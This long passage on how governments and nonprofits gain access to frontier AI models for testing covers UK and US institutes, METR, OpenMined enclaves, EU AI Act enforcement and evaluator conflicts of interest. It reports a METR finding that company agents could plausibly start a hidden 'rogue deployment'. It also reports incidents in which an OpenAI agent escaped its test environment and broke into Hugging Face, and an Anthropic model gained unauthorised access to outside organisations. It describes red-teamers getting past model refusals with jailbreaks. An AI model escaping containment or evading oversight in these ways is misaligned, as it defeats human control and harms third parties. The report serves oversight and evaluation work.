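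On paper this only delays AISI, but if the American review ended on the day of release, AISI would lose its chance to test the model beforehand. The British government said that AISI continued to work closely with both companies and with the US government. Unlike the EU's AI Office, AISI has little power to demand more, since its access depends on the goodwill of foreign companies that must also consider their own government.

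### Whether contractors get access too

An institute that receives a model may want to share it with the outside experts it pays. In its 2026 announcement, NIST mentioned evaluators from other parts of government but not contractors, and AISI has not explained when a contractor can join its lists of named staff. A developer would have good reason to object, because an unreleased model is one of its most valuable secrets and the contractor may also work for its competitors.

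Much of the work that governments buy doesn't require access to unreleased models. Deloitte could write chemistry questions and Analygence could write cybersecurity tasks without it, because the institute's own staff could run the tests later. Uplift trials usually take too long to finish before a release, so the volunteers can use models that are already on sale.

Red teaming is harder to separate in this way, because the attacker has to try something, read the answer and try again. The institute could have a contractor work on the institute's systems under its security rules, with the developer's consent. Or the developer could deal with the contractor directly, as developers did in Gray Swan's 2025 competition.

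Liu's article, published by the Federation of American Scientists, also proposes that research centres funded by the US government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models under the executive order. These centres already have secure buildings and contracts with the Department of Defense. The terms of their funding restrict work for other clients, so a developer might trust them more than a consultancy that could soon work for a rival.

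### METR's own agreements with four developers

METR, a nonprofit, has its own access to developers' models and does not rely on a government for it. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, it reached agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped negotiate them.

METR studied the most capable models that the companies were using internally, and received unpublished information such as how the companies used them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. METR also had to examine the companies' monitoring, because an agent able to start such a deployment might still fail in a company that watches its agents closely.

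METR has since proposed that developers let it investigate what their internal incidents reveal about a model's behaviour, whether their agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up their research. An institute that receives only a model cannot fully answer any of these questions.

In this respect METR's access was wider than anything NIST has announced for CAISI. CAISI has the advantage of being able to use classified information, which METR can't. But METR could publish its conclusions, and the developers had no right to approve the final report, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a secureainow commentary that recommends the exercise as a model for legislation.

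A developer may still control the evidence even if it cannot approve the conclusions. On 5 November 2026, METR published another report, on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had given METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. METR concluded that the rate of improvement had roughly doubled in a year, but Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

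Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, but he accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which for business.

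METR also needs developers' cooperation for most of its ordinary evaluations. It lists 15 reports on particular models, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose Chinese developers publish the weights, so METR did not need their permission. METR's agreements cover only METR, so a government that hired it would presumably still have to ask Anthropic before seeing what Anthropic had shown METR.

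### OpenMined and tests that keep both sides' secrets

Many of these difficulties arise because one side has to show the other something secret. CAISI signed its CRADA with OpenMined in March 2026 to study ways to avoid this. They will use OpenMined's PySyft software to research evaluations in which the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

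PySyft lets a researcher propose a question to the owner of a model from a distance, and the owner decides whether to approve it, as *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes. OpenMined combines this with other techniques. One is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. A test in an enclave could work like this:

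1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test and on what it may report, for example a single score.
2. The enclave produces a cryptographic proof that it is running exactly this program, and both sides check it.
3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the score.

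An enclave keeps the developer from seeing the questions and training its next model on them, and keeps the evaluator from seeing the weights and leaking them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both protections are essential and that existing methods particularly neglect protecting the evaluator. This fits AISI's experience, since it had to ask developers to promise not to log its tests. With an enclave, it could rely on a technical barrier instead.

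OpenMined first tried the method on a small scale with Anthropic and AISI staff. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied an open-source model in place of its own, and AISI hosted a set of biology questions called CAMEL-bio. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* presents this as proof that governments and AI companies can negotiate shared control of an evaluation. The pilot showed that the technology could run such a test, but Anthropic had not risked a secret model, so its lawyers and security staff had little reason to object.

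A trial in August 2026 was more convincing. Google DeepMind (2026) let outsiders test a Gemini Flash Lite model in what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Its partners were OpenMined, Singapore's AI safety institute, the benchmark developer MLCommons and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI developers. MLCommons and the Singapore institute contributed unpublished questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This time both sides had confidential material at risk, though Google would have more to lose with its best model than with Flash Lite, the small, cheap version of Gemini.

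The method could be especially useful to a country like Singapore, which can't put much pressure on an American developer. It suits tests with fixed questions and a score better than red-teaming, which requires reading the model's answers. Even on a scored test, an evaluator who sees only a low score can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or misunderstood the format. The evaluator also needs a way to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one the developer will release.

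CAISI's work with OpenMined may have little to do with dangerous abilities. NIST gave national security as one reason to keep data confidential, but its example of what the research could help measure was how much AI raises workers' productivity.

### The NIST consortium

NIST also uses CRADAs for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, universities and nonprofits. Members normally sign a CRADA with NIST and contribute expertise, tools or data to joint work on subjects such as red teaming and evaluating models' abilities.

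This lets NIST hear from many specialists at little expense before it writes guidance. Members learn early what the guidance may contain and can try to influence it. Developers have an interest in influencing it, since they may later have to explain why they did not follow it. A university researcher who thinks the draft is too weak can object in the same meeting, but will usually have less time to spend on it than a company with a policy department.

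A group this large is badly suited to sharing confidential material. OpenAI would not bring an unreleased model to a meeting with Google, and an evaluator would not show its best test questions to the companies it plans to test. The consortium can agree on how to describe a good test, but testing takes place under separate agreements. Membership is also weak evidence that an organisation has contributed anything, because a company could join, attend two meetings a year and mention the consortium on its website.

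### Joint tests by several countries

In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute ran its own tests in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and compared the results with those of earlier models. They also tested Claude's safeguards and got past them in most cases with known jailbreaks.

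The US institute tested o1 on 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The difference is only four challenges, which is weak evidence that o1 was generally better at hacking. Because the challenges were public, a model may also have seen the solutions in its training data. The institutes had little time and described their findings as preliminary.

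The two institutes mostly ran different tests, so their agreement did not confirm any particular score. To confirm a score, both would have to run the same test separately.

A wider group of institutes, including those of Singapore and Japan, came closer to this in 2025. They translated a common set of prompts into ten languages and tried them on two open-weight models. Another AI model graded the answers, and native speakers checked the grades. The tested models' safeguards were often somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and the grader made enough mistakes that people still had to check its work. The group could share everything because neither the models nor the prompts were very sensitive.

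The institutes still cooperate through a network now called the International Network for AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Microsoft names as a forum for its work with other countries. Cooperation is easiest on public models and shared methods. A joint test before release requires the developer to give the model to both institutes at about the same time, but in September 2026 the White House asked that AISI wait.

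## The European Union: a regulator that depends on contractors

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Commission can order developers to open their models for testing and fine those that refuse. The AI Office does this work for the whole EU. But it has hired contractors to write many of its tests, so a fine could depend on the contractors' work.

### Powers to question, test and restrict

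Article 89 of the AI Act lets the AI Office monitor whether developers comply with the Act and approved codes of practice. Downstream providers, which build another company's model into their own products, can complain about a developer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions* shows that they must describe the facts and explain which rule they think the developer broke. The European Commission says they must also identify themselves. This may discourage a small company that cannot work without the model. Some people who work for or with developers can report anonymously through a separate channel.

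Under Article 91, the Commission can send a developer a formal request for information. The request sets a deadline, and the Commission can fine the developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out the next step, which is testing the model itself. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate the model only if the documents provided are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from one of the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may then request access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

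Under Article 93, the European Commission can then ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk or restrict the availability of the model, according to the notice for its *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* tender. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. The Commission may demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and the computers that run it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests, whereas AISI can only request this. The Future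 of Life Institute (2026) supported the broad access powers when the rules were in draft.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

### The scientific panel

Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. The Commission took applications from June to September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. They serve for two years and can be reappointed.

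*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* governs the panel. At least four-fifths of the members must come from EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. This cap leaves room for members from small countries but limits how many experts the Commission can take from a country with a large AI research community. Members receive a fee only for tasks that the AI Office requests.

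During their term, members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. A ban on all contracts would exclude anyone who subscribes to a developer's chatbot. The rule does not cover earlier jobs, so Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, could join. Members must still declare any interests, including those of close relatives, that others might reasonably see as compromising. The panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

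The panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. At least half of the members plus one, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled, must vote for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, order an evaluation, take other measures or close the alert without acting. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information first, so the response to an urgent alert could take longer.

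Panel members who need a developer's documents for a task must also request them through the office. One-third of the panel must support the request, and the office can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate. The panel therefore can't investigate a developer on its own, although it would be awkward for the office to ignore a warning from 31 scientists it had chosen.

### A tender in six lots

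In 2025 the Commission invited bids to provide the AI Office with three years of technical assistance. The advance notice valued the contract at €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The contract notice of 10 July raised the estimate to €9.33 million and gave bidders until 25 August, as licitatia.ro's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025) shows.

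The Commission divided the work into six lots, five for different risks and the last for software to test AI agents. Two contractors' announcements, FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) and Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), name some of the winners.

| Lot | Subject | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
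| 2 | Cyber offence, or help with attacks on computer systems | Not named in either announcement |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | Not named in either announcement |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | FAR.AI as a subcontractor for red teaming; leader not named |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
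| 6 | Software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents | Not named in either announcement |

If the lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.56 million, or roughly €520,000 a year. That could pay for a small team and some software, but probably not for many laboratory trials. By comparison, AISI's contract with Prolific for study participants alone was worth £5 million.

The first five lots have similar tasks. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could contribute to harm, then propose thresholds for when a test result should cause concern. They adapt existing public tests and write new ones that stay private to the Commission, so that developers cannot train their models on the questions. They also design a standard procedure and report template, brief the office regularly on new models and incidents, and carry out red teaming or uplift studies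 when it asks for them.

Technopolis, a policy research consultancy, will provide some of the AI Office's tests for sociotechnical risks. Its work began in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028. The company had earlier helped the office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act.

### From a threat model to a decision

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation founded in 2022, leads the first lot and contributes red teaming. SaferAI works on risk modelling, GovAI on threat models, Nemesys Insights on CBRN threats and Equistamp on the software for running tests. SecureBio, which also has an agreement with CAISI, provides the biology tests (SecureBio, 2026).

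The work starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what currently stops them. Suppose the workshops conclude that many people with a little training in biology would fail because their experiments go wrong and they have no expert to ask. An AI model that could diagnose failed experiments would then remove an important obstacle, but one that could only recite a textbook would not, because those people already have the textbook.

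The contractors and the office would next choose a threshold. They might decide that a model is worrying if it diagnoses failed experiments as well as the average specialist. Ideally they would choose it before seeing any results, because otherwise a developer could object that the office had picked a threshold the developer's model was certain to exceed.

SecureBio then has to find or write the test. It plans to supply its existing Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical virology problems, and to write new questions for threats that existing tests do not cover. It has also promised to compare the models with human experts as part of its quality checks.

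Suppose the specialists average 30% and the model scores 45% with its safeguards off. The model has passed the threshold, but this result does not show that the public can use the ability. The testers repeat the questions on the version that customers use, and it refuses almost all of them. FAR.AI's red-teamers then spend two days working around the refusals and bring the score back up to 40%. These three results suggest that the model has a dangerous ability and that its safeguards do not contain it.

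The Commission could use the contractors' test results to support a request under Article 93 for better safeguards. A fine for failing to deal with the risk would require more evidence, because the AI Act punishes developers for breaking their obligations. If the developer had already found the weakness, reported it and started repairing it, the test alone might show no breach, but the same score would be much more damaging if the developer had assured the AI Office that its safeguards worked. Someone therefore has to compare the score with the developer's documents and legal duties.

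The developer could also cite the trial by Hong and colleagues to argue that good answers do not make a novice capable of laboratory work. The office could respond by ordering an uplift study under the contract, but that would add months to the case and use much of the money.

### Who has to defend the result

A contractor's finding can be evidence for a fine, but only the Commission can impose one. Before it does, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

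The developer also has a right to see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the developer can normally see the whole unredacted file, but they may not share its contents with the developer. These experts should therefore be able to check the private tests for bad questions or unfair marking without giving the questions to the people who train the model.

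The right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents, and the regulation does not specify whether a contractor's drafts count as internal, which leaves some room for dispute. A developer might want to see an earlier version of the test on which its model scored lower, while the Commission might argue that the draft was just preparation.

The Commission's own staff must be able to answer such objections. A contractor can explain how it marked the answers, but the staff must judge whether that explanation is good enough to rely on. Unless they can explain why the threshold is 30% and not 50%, and what would happen to the score if a tenth of the questions were wrong, they are mostly passing on the contractor's opinion.

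The office has some expertise of its own. In February 2026 its staff and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published a paper in *Science* on how to get useful information about risks without making tests too burdensome, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). A court might ask a similar question about an evaluation. But one paper does not show that the office has enough people to check five sets of contractors' tests.

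### Contractors that also work for developers

The tender notice's short description of the work does not mention suppliers that also work for developers. Rules on this would normally be in the longer tender specifications. The Commission has published more detailed rules for independent experts who carry out evaluations on its behalf under Article 92.

The Commission can choose these experts from people or organisations that answered an open call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use a procedure under the EU's general financial rules, which also cover public purchasing. That procedure might allow it to use companies like those in the six lots. If FAR.AI only writes a test and the AI Office runs it, FAR.AI may not need an appointment at all. But if FAR.AI itself tests a model that the developer was required to hand over, it would be carrying out an evaluation for the Commission,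 so the independence rules would seem to apply.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer concerned, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Contracts with rivals matter because an expert who works for Google could have a reason to judge OpenAI harshly. The Commission must also consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. The regulation does not specify whether that earlier work counts in the expert's favour.

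The Commission considers these factors, but none of them automatically disqualifies anyone. It could still appoint a red-teaming company that a developer had paid eight months earlier. This flexibility is useful because there are few experienced testers, but it also gives the developer a reason to object later. A company that last worked for a developer 13 months ago might escape close scrutiny, although the words "at least" allow the Commission to look further back.

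A developer can object to an expert at the start. The Commission may end the appointment if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This high standard is probably deliberate, since developers could otherwise delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another.

Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, is a member of the scientific panel, according to the European Commission. The panel advises the AI Office on how to evaluate models, and FAR.AI sells evaluations to the same office. The ban on contracts does not cover this overlap, because FAR.AI is not a developer, but the general duty to declare interests does. The Commission must also consider possible conflicts when it assigns members to a task. It could exclude Gleave from any review of the first lot and still ask his advice on other subjects.

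### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, in two groups. One concerned security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other, larger group went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. These requests concerned copyright and transparency, for which the office has little need of scientific specialists such as biologists.

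In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

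The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests on 25 November. The office had asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The panel had contributed some of the questions since a special meeting on 9 October. Contributing questions is a modest use of 60 experts, but companies can less easily avoid a question about every incident than one about the two already in the newspapers.

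No court has decided whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it exempts research and testing and applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but argued that the Act does apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

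Even on the official's reading, the Commission's powers may begin later than voluntary access does in Britain and America, where developers have let the institutes test models before release. The AI Office can demand far more, including the weights, but perhaps only after the developer has put the model on the market or something has gone wrong.

In its November account of the requests, the Commission credits the scientific panel and does not mention any test by a contractor. The office may have used contractors' briefings without saying so, since much of their work is private. It could also have had little need for their tests so far, because it was still asking for documents, and Article 92 allows an evaluation for compliance when documents are not enough. If the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic do not satisfy the office, the contractors for loss of control would probably be involved first.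 In November, ten months after Technopolis started its contract, the panel was still discussing what its own first work on evaluations should cover.

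## Conflicts of interest among evaluators, funders and officials

Before the European Commission appoints an outside expert to test a model, it has to consider who else has paid the expert and who owns the expert's firm. It is looking for conflicts of interest, which are ties that could bias a person's or an organisation's judgement, whether or not they do.

### What counts as a conflict

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge a question fairly for someone else and also stand to gain or lose from the answer. An AISI researcher with shares in OpenAI would have a conflict from the day AISI asked her to test an OpenAI model, even if she later wrote a harsh report.

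Bias is a leaning in the judgement itself. The researcher would be biased if she marked doubtful answers in OpenAI's favour, whether because she owned shares or because she admired the company. Corruption means using a position for private gain, for example by accepting the promise of a job in return for a better result. Closeness alone is much less serious. Two old friends, one at an institute and one at a developer, can talk every week without a conflict of interest if neither gains from the other's results, but a conflict arises if one hopes the other will hire her.

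Organisations usually treat a conflict of interest as something to manage, since having one is not misconduct. MIT (2017) advises its researchers, "When in doubt-disclose." It also adds up what a researcher receives from a single organisation, including pay, sponsored travel and shares, presumably because several small benefits can matter as much as one large one.

| Kind of conflict | What could bias the judgement | Main cases |
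|---|---|---|
| A supplier whose other clients are developers | The wish to keep or win developers' business | Faculty; Pattern Labs, now Irregular |
| A supplier that a developer partly owns or funds | The owner's commercial interests | Scale AI |
| A person with roles on both sides, at once or in turn | Loyalty, shares or the hope of a job | Paul Christiano; Elon Musk |
| Shared funders or convictions | The need for the next grant, or a belief that all the evaluators hold | White House advisers; METR |

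### Faculty and OpenAI's models

Faculty, which surveyed safeguards for AISI, resells other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advises clients on using them, as Jolly reported in the Guardian article *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (2025), but it does not build frontier models. A fuller version of the article, reprinted by Rainbow Radio as *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), adds that Faculty tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. AISI expected Faculty to be "a significant strategic collaborator" of its safeguards team.

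Faculty was therefore advising the government on weaknesses in leading models while earning money from one developer's products. If the survey had found OpenAI's safeguards much easier to get past than a rival's, a hospital about to buy an OpenAI system through Faculty might have changed its mind on hearing this, so Faculty would have had a reason to word the finding gently. This example is hypothetical, and neither Jolly nor the critics he quoted claimed that Faculty had altered a result.

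The government had earlier defended the choice of Faculty by saying that the company was "not conflicted through the development of their own model". This is true, but it rules out only a developer's conflict of interest. A reseller still has an interest, though a weaker one, because it can switch to another company's model if the first turns out badly.

Faculty told the Guardian that it had worked on AI safety for a decade and that governments and developers trusted it for that reason. It also cited "rigorous ethical policies and internal processes", but did not explain in its reply how it kept its work for AISI separate from the rest of its business. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, asked how Faculty ensured that its advice was unbiased and how it avoided using what it learned at AISI in its other activities. DSIT declined to discuss individual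 contracts.

Much of the public criticism concerned drones. Faculty was working with Hadean, a British start-up, on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and developing swarms. The Guardian understood that this work did not include weapons targeting, but Faculty cited confidentiality agreements and would not say whether it worked on drones that could use lethal force. About 70 of Faculty's roughly 400 employees worked in its defence unit, according to *Faculty AI's defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* (Coulter, 2025).

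Military work does not by itself make a company a worse judge of a chatbot's safeguards, though people may object to it for moral reasons. A conflict would arise if a defence client wanted to use one of the models in the survey. Faculty's partnership with Mistral, a French developer, is more relevant. The two companies planned to introduce each other to potential clients, and the head of Faculty's defence unit recommended models like Mistral's for military use. Coulter described the partnership in March 2025, the month the AISI survey was due to end.

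The Guardian disclosed its own conflict of interest in this story. Its ultimate owner, the Scott Trust, invests in a venture capital fund that holds a minority stake in Faculty. This indirect stake gave the newspaper a small financial reason to cover the company favourably, but it published a critical article.

### Irregular sells tests to both sides

Pattern Labs, which DSIT hired twice in 2024 for AISI, confirmed in September 2025 that it had changed its name to Irregular, when it announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures (Irregular, 2025). Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the company in 2023, and it tests, among other things, whether a model can get past antivirus software, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*.

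OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular to examine how people might misuse their models, according to Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* also lists the British government as a partner in checking models' cyber abilities. Unlike Faculty, which mainly helps clients use models, Irregular sells developers the same kind of judgement it sells to AISI.

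PublicTechnology reported that the second AISI contract covered models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. It began on 17 September 2024 and ran for six months, with an option for three more. OpenAI cites the contractor's tests in its documentation for o3, which it released in April 2025. Some of the contractor's work for OpenAI may therefore have overlapped with its work for AISI, but the dates do not prove it.

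Irregular could be biased by its wish to keep a client, and also because it might have to examine its own work. It helps developers design defences as well as test them, and it wrote a paper with Anthropic on protecting confidential data while a model is running. If AISI asked it to attack a defence it had helped design, a successful attack would embarrass Irregular. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and it can exist even when no further contract is at stake.

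The bias could also go the other way. A company that sells protection gains when people think the danger is serious, and AISI had commissioned both new attacks and the protections against them. Knowing that Irregular has clients on both sides is therefore not enough to predict whether its results would be too mild or too alarming. None of the reports of its work for AISI gives an example of either.

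Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* says that the British government and Anthropic both use SOLVE, Irregular's scoring framework. Sequoia has invested in Irregular and has a reason to praise it. But if the statement is right, an error in SOLVE could affect Anthropic's assessment and the government's check on it in the same way, so the two might agree and both be wrong.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

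In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute authorised Scale AI to test models. Four months later, Meta bought a stake in the company. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a file of checks on suppliers, cites a Reuters story of 13 June that put the stake at 49% and the price at $14 billion.

Ownership is usually a stronger tie than a contract. A company that dislikes one customer's demands can look for others, but it can't easily replace an owner with nearly half its shares. If Scale tested a Meta model, a bad result could harm Scale's largest investor, while a bad result for a Google model could help that investor. Google might also worry that confidential details of its model would reach Meta, and since the tests were voluntary, it could go elsewhere.

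The US institute could not have weighed the investment in February unless it knew that a deal was coming. Any check made only when a contract is signed has this weakness. A buyer can address it by requiring the supplier to report any change of ownership and keeping the right to end the contract or remove certain models from it. The published announcements do not show whether the institute had such terms.

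They also do not show that Scale tested any model for the institute after Meta invested, so there is no known result that Meta could be accused of influencing. The stake did not stop South Korea's AI Safety Institute from signing a memorandum with Scale on evaluation and governance in October 2025, according to Scale AI (2025).

### Paul Christiano's roles

In September 2023 a Frontier AI Taskforce report introduced Christiano as a member of the Taskforce's advisory board and a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The same report announced a partnership with ARC Evals, which was still part of ARC. On 19 September, 12 days after the report, ARC Evals announced its plan to leave ARC, and in December it became a separate nonprofit called METR, as the list of posts in METR's *Updates* shows.

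Christiano was therefore advising a public body that had chosen part of his own organisation as a partner. The Taskforce's report gave both names, so readers could work out the connection, but it did not point this out or explain who had chosen the partner. Christiano may have recommended ARC Evals, or had nothing to do with the decision. ARC Evals' earlier work for OpenAI and Anthropic would have made it an obvious choice anyway.

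It is also unclear what he could have gained. ARC was a nonprofit, so it had no shares that could rise in value, and the Taskforce did not mention any payment. But a government partnership improves a nonprofit's reputation, which helps it raise money, and can spread its founder's ideas about which dangers to test for. These interests are real but much weaker than a shareholding.

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and returned in September 2026 as a member of its nonprofit board. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of its commercial arm. In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj described him as a technology adviser to the US government. If he still held that post, he was advising that government on AI while helping to govern one of the companies it tests.

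Christiano serves on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which had four members and the power to halt a release when Fortune (2025) described it. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Even though he has criticised the company, the public would need to know about his board seat if he advised officials on how strictly to test OpenAI.

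### Other people on both sides

Elon Musk had a more direct conflict in early 2025. His company xAI had signed an agreement to work with the US AI Safety Institute, while DOGE, the government cost-cutting programme he led, was threatening the institute's future, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). Most of the institute's employees were on probation, which made them easier to dismiss. They could reasonably have feared losing their jobs if they wrote a harsh report on an xAI model.

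Axios reported in March that DOGE had spared the institute, partly because members of Congress and technology companies supported it. Its report contains no sign that Musk asked for lenient treatment or that anyone gave it. But the conflict was serious because he had power over the testers as well as an interest in their findings. Christiano, as an adviser, had no comparable power over AISI's staff.

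Past employment is a weaker tie if the person has sold any shares and does not plan to return. Heidy Khlaaf, who had worked at OpenAI before she led the Taskforce's project with Trail of Bits, has since become a public critic of developers. In The Intercept's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal*, she called it a conflict of interest to trust companies to report the risks of their own products. Her case may not be typical of former employees, but it shows that past employment does not reliably predict a person's opinions.

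Governments may also lose useful people if they treat a former job as disqualifying. Axios reported in May 2026 that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was forced out as CAISI's director after four days and replaced by Chris Fall. If his work at Anthropic was the reason, CAISI gave up a director who knew from the inside how a developer works. It could instead have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, although that would be awkward for the head of a centre with only a few large developers to test.

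### Shared funders and shared beliefs

A nonprofit with no AI developers among its clients may still depend on a funder with a stake in one. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes such a case. Jason Matheny, the founding director of a research centre at Georgetown University, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. He and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic.

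The hires and the ties are documented, but their effect on policy is much harder to establish. The staff may have favoured these policies because of their funder, or the funder may equally have supported them because they already held the same views about AI before they met. Both explanations lead to the same advice, so an outsider cannot tell them apart by reading it. The newspaper reported that some people regarded the arrangement as a conflict of interest. Under the definition used here, it was one if the staff hoped for further money or jobs from the funder.

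Public bodies can be the shared funder too. METR lists AISI among its donors, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office on assessing loss of control. Another METR donor, Schmidt Sciences, backs AISI's Alignment Project alongside several developers. If AISI published a badly designed test of AI agents, METR would be one of the organisations best able to explain its flaws, but would have to criticise a donor to do so. This concerns METR's independence from governments, which gets less attention than its independence from developers.

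A belief can bias an evaluator, but it is not a tie and so does not create a conflict of interest. METR, for example, openly states its view that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. That view might lead it to interpret an ambiguous result more severely than a sceptic would, but METR earns nothing extra from a particular score.

Shared beliefs become a problem when a public institute asks several evaluators to check each other. If they all think autonomous agents are the main danger, they may agree about an alarming result and overlook a less striking but serious weakness in ordinary software. The institute would do better to give the work to someone who disagrees with them, since publishing the evaluators' shareholdings would not help.

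### Will paid evaluators be lenient?

The usual argument that developers' money makes evaluators lenient needs four premises:

1. The developer decides whether the evaluator gets more work.
2. The developer prefers a good result to a bad one.
3. The evaluator needs the work enough to care.
4. The evaluator can make a result milder without being caught.

Developers choose their own evaluators when they pay for the tests. When AISI pays, a developer has no direct say in the choice, but it may still be a client of the evaluator for other work. If someone other than the developer always assigned the evaluator, evaluators would face much less pressure to please developers.

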